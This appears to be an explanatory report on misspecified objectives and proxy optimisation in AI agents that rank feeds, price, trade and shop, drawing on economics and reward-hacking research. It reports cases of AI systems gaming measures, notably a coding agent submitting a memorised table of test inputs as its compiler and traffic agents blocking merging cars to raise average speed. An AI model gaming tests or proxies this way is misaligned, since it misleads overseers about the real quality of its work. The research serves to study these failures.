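# Misspecified objectives in AI agents that act in markets: clicks, price moves and other proxies

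## Who sets an agent's preferences, and what can be wrong with them

An algorithmic agent is a computer program that chooses its own actions to pursue an objective, with little or no human direction at each step. Such programs rank the posts and products people see online, set prices, trade securities and, more recently, shop for individual customers. Economics usually starts with people who already have preferences, but a program has none until somebody supplies them. People usually supply something a computer can count, such as clicks or the next move in a share price, which may not match the outcome somebody wanted.

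An agent's *objective* is the quantity or instruction that people build, train or tell it to pursue. The *operator* is the firm or person who deploys the agent and sets its objective. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that the agent pursues in place of the outcome somebody wants, such as clicks in place of user welfare. *User welfare* means how well off users are by their own considered judgement. *Misspecification* is a difference between the objective as written and the outcome its writer wanted. In a *conflict of interest*, the objective serves the operator as intended but harms users or others.

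An agent's "preferences" are shorthand for a pattern in its behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) attributes a goal to a program when it appears to pursue that goal competently. Neither this usage nor anything below requires the program to have anything like a desire.

### How an objective reaches an agent

The most explicit way to set an agent's preferences is through a reward in reinforcement learning. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens, and the program tries actions and shifts towards those that bring a higher total. A shop's pricing agent, for example, might receive each day's profit as its reward and learn what to charge by trying different prices. Anything the designer leaves out of the reward, such as whether a customer felt cheated, does not count unless it also affects profit. *An Economy of AI Agents*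 (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys experiments with learning algorithms that set prices and trade securities.

The objective of a feed or product search is usually a quantity to predict and rank by. For example, a model estimates how likely the user is to click on each item, and a short piece of code sorts the items by that estimate. The sorting rule determines the objective. Even very accurate click predictions don't show that clicks were the right thing to sort by, so the feed can still be bad, and a team that tracks only prediction error won't notice.

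People can now also give instructions in words to agents built on large language models. Hadfield and Koh quote an example from the technologist Mustafa Suleyman, for an agent starting with $100,000: "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". The instruction sets a sum, a rough deadline and a budget, but doesn't cover fake reviews, refunds, tax, or whether losing the whole $100,000 would be acceptable.

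Training on human feedback is the least visible way to set an agent's preferences. People score a language model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their scores, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs with high predicted scores. A shopping assistant trained this way learns to write recommendations that raters liked when they read them. The raters didn't go on to use the products, so their scores don't measure whether a recommended vacuum cleaner was still a good choice after two years. Some developers instead write down a set of principles and train the model to choose outputs that it predicts will fit them.

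One product can combine several of these. A shopping agent's preferences may come from its developer's training, the raters' tastes, hidden standing instructions from the operator, and the user's requests. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers who may shape an agent's objective in ways its user cannot detect. The operator may not fully know what shaped the agent's preferences either. Hadfield and Koh write that AI agents are optimisers, yet "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

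### What an employee would have filled in

A human employee often gets instructions just as short, and they mostly work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, illustrate the difference with an example from earlier work on AI accidents. A robot earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward function contains nothing about vases. A person hired to carry the boxes would walk around the vase, even under a contract that pays per box and doesn't mention vases.

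She does so because courts and custom add implied terms to her written contract. If she ignored them, she might have to pay for what she broke, lose the job, damage her reputation or simply feel ashamed. Both sides know about these terms when they sign, which makes it sensible to sign an incomplete contract.

Economists and lawyers call a contract incomplete if it does not fix the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, and nobody can write a complete one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield show that most of the reasons have a counterpart in reward design. Neither contract drafters nor reward designers can foresee every circumstance, and both drafting and engineering take effort. A court cannot verify whether a builder was courteous, and a programmer may not know how to turn courtesy into a signal an algorithm can learn from. Parties to a contract sometimes leave a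 gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and renegotiate, much as a designer plans to revise the reward after release, although by then the agent is already acting in the market. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so the practical problem is how to design agents well when their objectives will remain incomplete.

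The comparison dates from 2018, and the robot in it has only a numerical reward. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about vases, manners and refunds, and would very likely steer around the vase. The gap has therefore narrowed for instructions given in words. It is less clear how far an operator can rely on this. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a language model only to write insecure code, and the model then also suggested that a user who had trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. Narrow later training can evidently disturb whatever gives a model its common sense. An agent also has no livelihood to lose, so any fine or loss of reputation has to fall on the operator.

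### Rewarding what can be measured

Managers knew of this problem long before it appeared in software. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, describes an insurer that wanted to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. The count was correct and easy to collect, but it mostly captured underpayments, because patients who received too much usually kept quiet. New staff soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!"

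Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out the logic behind such cases. In their simplest version a homeowner hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but has no measure of care, which covers attention to detail and helpful advice. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a bonus rate, *a*, times measured punctuality. The model makes three assumptions:

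- An hour costs the contractor the same whichever task it goes to.
- The contractor will willingly work some number of hours without any bonus, because people take satisfaction in work up to a point.
- A job done with no care at all is worth nothing to the homeowner, however punctual.

If the bonus rate *a* is positive, the contractor spends every hour on punctuality, because an hour of care is just as tiring and earns no bonus. The job is finished on time but is worthless to the homeowner. If *a* is zero, the contractor still works the hours they are willing to work without a bonus and doesn't mind how those hours are divided, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix and get something of value. A negative *a* also fails, because the contractor then spends no time on punctuality and works less overall. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable,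 and even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

Real tasks seldom compete so completely. In general, the best bonus depends on the value of an extra unit of measured effort minus *k* times the value of an extra unit of unmeasured effort, where *k* is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. When *k* is large, the bonus should shrink and can even turn negative. When *k* is negative, because doing one task makes the other easier, the bonus should grow. For any proxy, a designer can ask what the agent stops doing when it does more of what the proxy measures.

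A feed has a limited number of slots, so a post that wins one on predicted clicks pushes another post out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the lesson to AI using the example of a self-driving car. If the reward for considerate driving is much less reliable than the reward for speed, engineers may be right to reward speed less strongly than they could. They add that designers should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on the same economics to explain reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well by exploiting flaws in its evaluation. The worry is also close to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once the measure becomes the target.

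Half of the result does not transfer to algorithms, though. The fixed wage works because the contractor is already willing to do decent work and take direction, but a ranking algorithm with no objective produces an arbitrary order. An operator who reduces the reward for clicks therefore has to reward something else. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take one option from the economics of ownership, where a bad incentive is sometimes fixed by selling the firm to the agent, who then cares about everything that affects its profits. For a photo-tagging system on a social network, this would mean a reward that also reflects the size of the network, advertising revenue, staff retention and bad press. That target is broader, but those returns arrive slowly, and it would be hard to tell how much of any change came from the tagging.

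### Failures that only look like misspecification

Kerr lists hypocrisy among his causes, because the person who sets the reward is sometimes getting the behaviour they wanted, whatever they say in public. His example is American judges who campaign as tough on crime with money largely from defence lawyers. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) offers a kinder explanation, that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals and may need to reward one while hoping for the other. In either case, nobody will want to correct the "mistake" when an outsider reports it.

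One way to tell a misspecified objective from a conflict of interest is to show the operator the full results, including the harm to users, and ask whether they would now change the objective. If they would, the objective was misspecified. Otherwise, the operator has a conflict of interest, which better measurement will not fix because they already have the measure they want. For example, a shopping agent that quietly favours an advertiser's products may be working perfectly from its developer's point of view. A rule, a competitor or a different source of revenue might help in that case.

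A software fault is a different problem from a misspecified objective. In 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital deployed new code incorrectly, which triggered a defective function in its order router. According to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2013), the function could not recognise filled orders. It sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while attempting to fill 212 customer orders, and cost the firm over $460 million. The objective of filling those customers' orders was sound, and rewording it would not have helped.

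The hardest case to recognise is an agent that has learned a goal other than the one specified, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that was rewarded only for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. In training, a scripted bot always took the right order, so the agent could succeed by following it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It still avoided obstacles, but it kept incurring penalties, even though the reward was correct and the agent received the penalties as inputs. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes such failures to training in which the intended goal and some other goal produce the same behaviour, so the difference shows only in later situations. Similarly, a trading agent correctly rewarded for returns but trained only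 on rising markets could have learned to hold shares even when prices fall.

The record of rewards usually distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from misspecification. A misgeneralised goal lowers the written score once conditions change, whereas a misspecified objective leaves the score high while the outcome disappoints. The remedies also differ, since more varied training can fix misgeneralisation without a change to the reward. In a small grid game, Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. These agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of the apples that earned reward. Agents trained with the same reward on more varied episodes of 100 steps did not. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can occur together, when an agent is given an imperfect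 objective and also generalises it badly.

### One objective, judged by user, quarter and firm

An ad-funded feed might rank posts by predicted clicks. A click shows that a headline drew the user in. Treating it as evidence that the post was good for the user relies on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what is good for them. If users later regret an evening spent clicking, the objective is wrong for them.

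Clicks may be exactly the right objective for an operator that wants revenue this quarter. Advertisers pay for human exposure, as Stocker and Lehr note, and more clicks generally mean more pages and advertisements seen. Such an operator has not misspecified the agent's objective, and the harm to users comes from a conflict of interest between them and the operator.

Over several years the objective may again be an error, this time for the firm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research, and an acknowledgement by Facebook, that optimising click rates may damage long-term engagement, meaning recorded use such as clicks, watch time and return visits. The evidence does not establish that it does, but even a small effect could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ranking by clicks immediately raises revenue per user by 5% but also raises the share of users who leave each quarter from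 2% to 4%. In the first quarter the firm earns 5% more. By the fourth it earns less than it would have under the old ranking, and after six quarters its total revenue is lower too. The firm would have approved the change after a one-quarter trial that measured only revenue. Kerr's table of common follies includes the same mistake, in which firms hope for long-term growth but reward quarterly earnings.

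The ranking code is identical in all three cases, but they differ in whose outcome the clicks stand for and how long anyone waits before judging it. So the first step in writing an objective, before choosing a measure, is to state whose outcome matters and over what period. If the statement is "Predicted clicks stand for our advertising revenue over the next three months", any reader can see that it leaves out users and everything after those three months. A writer who instead states that "Predicted clicks stand for what users will be glad to have read, a year from now" is committed to finding out whether that is true.

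## Estimating how far optimisation enlarges a small error

Suppose predicted clicks are a fairly good guide to what users are glad to have read, with some exceptions. How much harm the exceptions do depends on *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly an agent selects for high values of its objective. A feed that leans slightly towards items with high click rates shows users much the same things as before, but one that shows only the most-clicked item exposes them fully to whatever is wrong with that item.

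### Five items and one misleading click rate

In an invented example small enough to work by hand, a feed can show five items, each with a click rate and a value to the user in arbitrary units. A negative value means the user would rather not have seen the item.

| Item | Click rate | Value to user |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | −2 |
| B | 4% | 0 |
| C | 6% | 2 |
| D | 8% | 4 |
| E | 10% | 0 |

For items A to D, the value equals the click rate minus 4. Item E would be worth 6 by the same rule, but its headline attracts readers to an article that is of no use to them. Across all five items, the correlation between clicks and value is about 0.55, which many teams would accept in a proxy.

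The agent shows each item with probability proportional to exp(*b* × click rate), where the click rate is in percentage points and *b* is the optimisation pressure. At *b* = 0, every item appears equally often. At *b* = 0.5, two extra percentage points of click rate make an item about 2.7 times as likely to appear.

| Pressure *b* | Average click rate | Share of showings for E | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
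| 0 | 6.0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 8.1% | 47% | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 8.9% | 64% | 1.09 |
| 1 | 9.7% | 86% | 0.50 |
| no limit | 10.0% | 100% | 0 |

A little pressure helps users, mostly by making item A rarer. By *b* = 0.3 items A and B are both rare, so further pressure mainly replaces D with E, losing 4 units each time. At about *b* = 0.72 users do no better than if the feed picked items at random, and beyond that they do worse. The average click rate rises throughout, so an operator who watches only clicks sees steady improvement.

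Under this weighting rule, a small increase in *b* changes the average value by that increase times the covariance between click rate and value, with each item weighted by how often the feed currently shows it. The covariance is positive when items with above-average click rates also tend to have above-average value. The feed is below the peak while the covariance is positive and past it once the covariance is negative. The covariance starts at 3.2, reaches zero near *b* = 0.28 and is about −1.2 at *b* = 0.5. The correlation of 0.55 describes a feed that shows all five items equally, so it becomes less relevant as soon as the agent starts to select.

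### Outcomes the objective leaves out

Item E's click rate is misleading. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that an objective can do as much damage by leaving something out, even if everything in it is worth having.

In the model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The agent's objective includes only *J* of them (*J* < *L*). All the attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point the agent can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent keeps improving its objective for as long as it can. The results hold for any optimisation method.

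Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. An even split would give each attribute 5, for a total of 20. An agent that maximises only those two takes each to about 7.1 and leaves the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. The simulation started from a feed with high diversity and well-being. True utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell. It ended below its starting point whichever two attributes the objective included.

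Their first theorem shows that if the agent settles on a final state, every unnamed attribute must be at its lowest possible value. If one were still higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a named attribute. It would then score higher on its objective, so the earlier state could not have been final. The contractor in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model sacrifices care to improve punctuality for the same reason.

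An attribute at its floor need not be a disaster, and the second theorem covers when it is. Choose any level of true utility, however low. If the floor of some unnamed attribute is low enough, the agent will end up below that level. This holds for every incomplete objective exactly when the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions that are enough to ensure this:

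- Utility and resource use are both sums of separate contributions from each attribute.
- Raising an attribute always uses at least some fixed minimum of resources per unit.
- The benefit per unit of resources never rises as an attribute grows, and eventually shrinks towards zero.

This can happen with only two attributes. Suppose a platform divides one unit of effort between how attractive its listings look, *a*, and how accurate they are, *c*, so that *a* + *c* = 1. True utility is ln *a* + ln *c*, but the agent maximises *a* alone. At *a* = 0.2, utility is −1.83. Shifting 0.01 of effort to attractiveness adds about 0.05 to utility through attractiveness and subtracts about 0.01 through accuracy, so the shift raises true utility. Utility peaks at −1.39 when *a* = 0.5. At *a* = 0.9, the same shift adds about 0.01 and subtracts about 0.1. Utility falls to −4.62 at *a* = 0.99 and continues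 to fall without limit as *c* approaches zero.

The loss disappears or shrinks if the assumptions change. If true utility were simply *a* + *c*, every split would give a utility of 1 and the incomplete objective would do no harm. If attractiveness and accuracy did not compete for effort, the agent would have no reason to lower accuracy. If a law kept *c* at 0.1 or more, utility could not fall below −2.41, even with *a* as high as the law allowed. The theorems also describe what happens eventually, not how quickly, so an agent that works slowly or controls few resources may do little harm for years. For a given product, it helps to ask which outcomes missing from the objective the agent can trade away. A ranking algorithm can sacrifice diversity and accuracy when it fills the slots on a page, but not much beyond what those slots affect.

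### Measures that contain random error

A proxy may also differ from the goal because of ordinary error. We can model a seller's average rating (the measure) as the seller's true quality (the goal) plus an error. A shopping agent that picks the highest-rated seller selects for both quality and error, because a high rating can come from good service or from a run of generous reviewers.

The mildest case has a goal and an error that are independent, average zero and follow normal distributions (bell curves). The expected goal of a seller with measure *m* is then

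*m* × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the error has a quarter of the goal's variance, the fraction is 0.8. A seller who scores 1 point above average is on average 0.8 points better, and one who scores 3 points above average is 2.4 points better. The shortfall grows from 0.2 to 0.6, but a higher score still means a better seller however selective the agent becomes.

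Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to normal errors that depend on the goal. The expected goal still rises without limit, provided that the goal varies more than the error does. They call this case benign because the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers shrinks towards zero without harm. The top scorers all have nearly the same score, so the score is little help in telling which of them is best.

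In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show that the outcome depends on the error's tail, or how often very large errors occur. They combined a goal limited to values between 0 and 1 with an independent error that followed a power law, under which very large errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. As selection tightened, the expected value of the goal rose, then dropped sharply, and finally returned to the average for unselected items. No seller is good enough to earn an enormous score on quality alone, so such a score must come from an enormous error, which a bad seller is as likely to have as a good one. With an exponential error, whose tail is thinner than a power law's, the goal levelled off instead of falling.

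In their power-law case, with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting fewer than about the top half of candidates can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, their rule of thumb puts the limit at roughly one candidate in 50 billion. Correlation alone therefore gives very little idea of how selective an agent can safely be.

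Errors that depend on the goal can do still more damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal, yet tight selection pushes the expected goal down without limit because the error has the thickest tails for the worst items. Fraudulent sellers might fit this pattern if most earn poor ratings and a few earn extremely high ones. In a different example with a heavy-tailed error that depends on the goal, Majka and El-Mhamdi found that selection took the goal to its minimum. The goal reached its minimum faster when the tail was somewhat lighter, so the thickness of the tail alone does not determine how bad the result will be.

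El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose designers underestimate how far its suggestions shift a user's tastes. They drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm and scored each one twice, first with the designers' estimate of this shift and then with the true figure. The two scores correlated at 0.8. The version with the highest score under the designers' estimate got 61,099 on that score but 986 on the true one, while the highest true score of any version was 56,539. The model is extremely simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang say it is not compelling evidence about real systems. They suspect that heavy-tailed errors are likely wherever an agent changes its own environment, and mention finance, where trading moves prices. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common such errors are in practice.

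### The four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the law as an effect that amplifies misspecification. The paper uses a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) also summarises. The market examples here are invented.

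- **Regressional:** the proxy is an imperfect indicator of the goal, and selection picks up the difference. An investment agent that buys last year's best fund gets some skill and some luck, and the luck does not carry over.
- **Extremal:** the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range and stops doing so beyond it. Among ordinary shops a cheaper handbag is a better deal, but at 95% off it is probably counterfeit.
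- **Causal:** the proxy and the goal move together, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Satisfied customers come back often. An app that sends more notifications gets more return visits without satisfying anyone.
- **Adversarial:** somebody games the proxy. When shopping agents start to rank sellers by reviews, some sellers buy reviews.

Past data are more useful for predicting some kinds than others. *Embedded Agency* treats the regressional kind as the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule can discount a high score for the luck it probably contains. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate, since most past data come from the ordinary range. Item E, for example, can't be predicted from the pattern in the other four items. An experiment can expose the causal kind by changing the proxy and measuring the effect on the goal. Data from before the agent's launch may be useless for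 predicting the adversarial kind, because nobody yet had a reason to cheat.

### Do stronger agents exploit a proxy harder?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, claims that the risks of reward hacking "scale directly with model capabilities". The relationship in the experiments is less simple, partly because "stronger" can mean that an agent is a larger model, has trained for longer, or searches through more options.

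Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran one of the first systematic tests. Their four simulations covered road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents on each, and also scored the agents on the true reward. Their main measure of an agent's strength was the size of its neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents improved on the proxy. In four of those five, the fall was abrupt and came with a visible change in behaviour.

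The best-known case involves cars joining a motorway. The true reward included average commuting time, and the proxy replaced it with average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disturbance to other traffic. Larger ones stopped the merging cars on the slip road, which kept the many cars on the motorway moving fast. This case needs care as evidence about small errors, because the proxy was poor to begin with. It was negatively correlated with the true reward, whereas Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most of their cases.

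Their other measures of strength complicate the result further, because the effect of a stronger agent could depend on the measure even for a single proxy. In Riverraid, a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but reduced the true reward when an agent trained on it for long enough.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied language models trained on human feedback. Because human ratings are expensive, they replaced the raters with a "gold" model of 6 billion parameters. This model generated 100,000 comparisons between outputs, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* (generating *n* answers and keeping the one that the proxy scored highest),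 and tracked how the gold model scored its outputs.

The gold score rose and then fell. Let *d* be the distance between the optimised model's outputs and those of the original model (technically, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The gold score, counted from the starting level, followed

best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-*n*, the peak comes at *d* = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from tests with *n* up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with *n* up to 60,000. Independent normal errors cannot produce such a fall, so they attribute it mainly to extremal effects. Larger proxy models and more data gave higher gold scores.

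They also compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started out better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. Size alone did not make the model exploit the proxy more, though two sizes are weak evidence of a trend. The gold model was also only a substitute for people, so the experiment did not measure any difference between what raters reward and what users want.

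Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the goal. They generated many small decision problems, such as grids and branching trees. For each, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the goal, and blended the two to make proxies at various distances from it. The goal first rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points, so a fall was common but not inevitable. That figure counts any fall, however slight, and depends on how the researchers generated the problems, so it is a poor guide to the odds for a real feed.

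Karwowski and colleagues also give a geometric explanation. They represent each possible behaviour as a point inside a solid with flat faces, and each reward as a direction. If the angle between the proxy and the goal is below 90 degrees, the agent's first steps improve both. Eventually the agent reaches a face, which is a limit on what it can do, and has to move along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may lead away from the goal. The agent turns again at each new face, so a fall in the true reward becomes more likely as optimisation pressure increases, though it is less likely when the angle between proxy and goal is small.

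More recently, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, so the researchers used the gap between visible and hidden pass rates to measure reward hacking. In one case, an agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs as its compiler. The gap was smaller for stronger models, as judged by a general knowledge test, but it grew with the size of the task. Among the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code.

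This seems to contradict the survey, but the gap can reflect poor programming as well as exploitation of the tests. A weak model may pass simple tests and fail combined ones just because it programs badly. Stronger models may have smaller gaps mainly because more of their visible score reflects working code. The distinction may matter little to an operator, since the proxy overstates quality either way. The result on search is more informative because it holds the model fixed. Giving agents more rounds to improve their code did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps widened.

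Training also seems to matter a good deal. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests language-model agents that use tools, and compares sibling models to study the effect of reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, reports such a comparison for two DeepSeek models. The exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning. This comparison covers only one pair of models, both now old, under one test protocol. The review draws no conclusion about a general effect of scale, because exploit rates from different tests also reflect differences in prompts, architecture and tasks.

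*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) provides some evidence of a model-size threshold for reward hacking. It examines whether models can predict what an evaluator will accept. In its test environment, this ability and visible reward hacking both emerged above a certain model size, and only models with the ability visibly hacked the reward. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, versions trained to follow instructions had more of the ability than the originals. Llama 3's score, for example, rose from 0.65 to 0.82. Safety training partly kept such models from acting on the ability.

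These experiments support a narrower claim than the survey's. More training or search against a fixed, flawed proxy often makes outcomes worse after some point. A more capable model may do better or worse, depending on whether it uses its extra ability to do the real task or to exploit the flaw.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate that point in advance. They regard a harmful fall as the plausible default under strong optimisation, and conclude that developers need to limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. Gao and colleagues predicted their curves well beyond the data they had fitted, but they could query the gold model as often as they liked. Maier and colleagues' argument is strongest where nobody can measure the goal, such as the effect of a feed on its users several years later. It is less clear that a fall is the default, since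 the large majority of Karwowski's cases did not show one.

### When a small error stays small

If the measure is never wrong by more than δ for any option the agent can choose, the option with the highest measure is at most 2δ worse than the best one, because the measure can overrate the chosen option by δ and underrate the best by δ. This guarantee requires no assumptions about tails or distributions. It depends on the largest error among the options the agent can choose, not the average error. In the five-item feed, with click rate minus 4 as the estimate of value, the average error is only 1.2, but the error on item E is 6. Full optimisation selects E, which is worth 4 units less than the best item.

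The agent's range of options therefore matters as much as the quality of the proxy. A purchasing agent that chooses among 40 vetted suppliers will encounter fewer extreme errors than one that applies the same scoring rule to suppliers across the whole web.

Errors also matter less when the goal varies enormously. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if both goal and error follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, the measure becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the highest-scoring options. An agent that scouts for bestselling books might be in this position, since a few titles outsell the rest many times over and errors in early sales figures are modest by comparison.

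Incomplete objectives also have a safe range. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in the proxy raise true utility if the objective includes the attributes that currently bring the most benefit per unit of resources and the agent wastes nothing. In the two-attribute example, this range runs from *a* = 0.2 to *a* = 0.5. At that point effort becomes better spent on accuracy, so the original objective needs to change.

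Sometimes the proxy and the goal require the same skill. In another of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid tests, the proxy rewarded the agent for keeping its plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks generally steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

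## Choosing a measurable proxy and testing it before use

Suppose a feed's designers want users to be glad, a year from now, of what they read today. The designers can't wait a year to judge each ranking, so they need a proxy they can measure within days or weeks. Online platforms face the same problem whenever they run A/B tests, which give a random group of users a new version of a product and compare them with users of the old one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from 26 experts at 15 platforms and four universities. A typical test at these platforms lasts between three days and three months, which is too short to show the outcomes the platforms care about most.

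A designer can work in this order:

1. List candidate measures for the outcome.
2. Write down how a change in each measure would lead to a change in the outcome.
3. Check in past experiments whether the measure and the outcome moved together.
4. Weight the measures that pass.
5. Set *guardrails*, which are measures the agent may not worsen beyond a set limit while it pursues its objective.
6. Record what none of the measures capture.

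Most published methods for choosing a proxy are designed for teams that use it to approve or reject finished changes. An agent that pursues the same proxy directly optimizes for it much more strongly, so a proxy that is good enough for a team may not be for an agent. The most relevant experiment compares two groups that differ only in the objective the agent pursues.

### From the measure to the outcome

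*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a software fault gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so by these figures the fault looked like a large improvement. Users searched more because their first search had failed, and they clicked on more advertisements because these looked relevant compared with the poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues expected such users to move to a competitor over time.

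Splitting the number of queries into its parts shows where the path to the outcome breaks. Monthly queries equal

users × sessions per user × queries per session,

where a session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experimenters fix the number of users when they form the groups, so an experiment can't show a change in it. More sessions per user is a good sign, since satisfied people come back. More queries per session usually means that people are struggling, although fewer can mean that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user a key part of Bing's criterion, and wanted queries per session to fall only if users still completed their tasks. They wanted revenue to rise only without harm to measures such as sessions per user. They assumed, but could not test in an experiment, that a better experience would eventually bring more users.

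The software that counts clicks can also miscount. In another Microsoft experiment, users seemed to click more after extra code had made the page slightly slower. When a user leaves a page, some browsers cancel the message that records the click, and Safari sometimes lost over half of these messages. The delay let more of them through. An increase that appears only in such browsers is a sign of this error.

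### What a surrogate has to capture

A *surrogate* is a short-term measure used to predict a long-term outcome. In the strict statistical sense, a surrogate is valid if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Once we know a user's surrogate value and background, knowing which treatment the user received should not improve our prediction of the outcome.

Suppose a shopping agent adds a delivery charge from the second order onwards. First-week sales stay the same, but fewer customers remain after six months. The charge affects retention in a way that first-week sales don't reflect, so they are not a valid surrogate for retention when testing this change, even if they predicted it perfectly for every earlier one.

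The surrogate index of Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang combines several short-term measures to cover more of these paths. An analyst takes past users whose long-term outcome is known, fits a model that predicts it from their early behaviour and background, and applies the model to everyone in the new experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the average prediction for users of the new version minus the average for users of the old one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each active day in the first fortnight adds 4 percentage points to a user's predicted chance of staying for six months, and each complaint subtracts 3. A change that adds 0.2 active days and 0.1 complaints per user then has a predicted effect of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 percentage points.

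*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind this estimate:

- **Unconfoundedness:** within the experiment, nothing beyond the recorded background affects both which version users get and how they fare. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** the short-term measures together carry the whole effect of the change.
- **Comparability:** the same early behaviour predicts the same outcome for past users as for users in the experiment.

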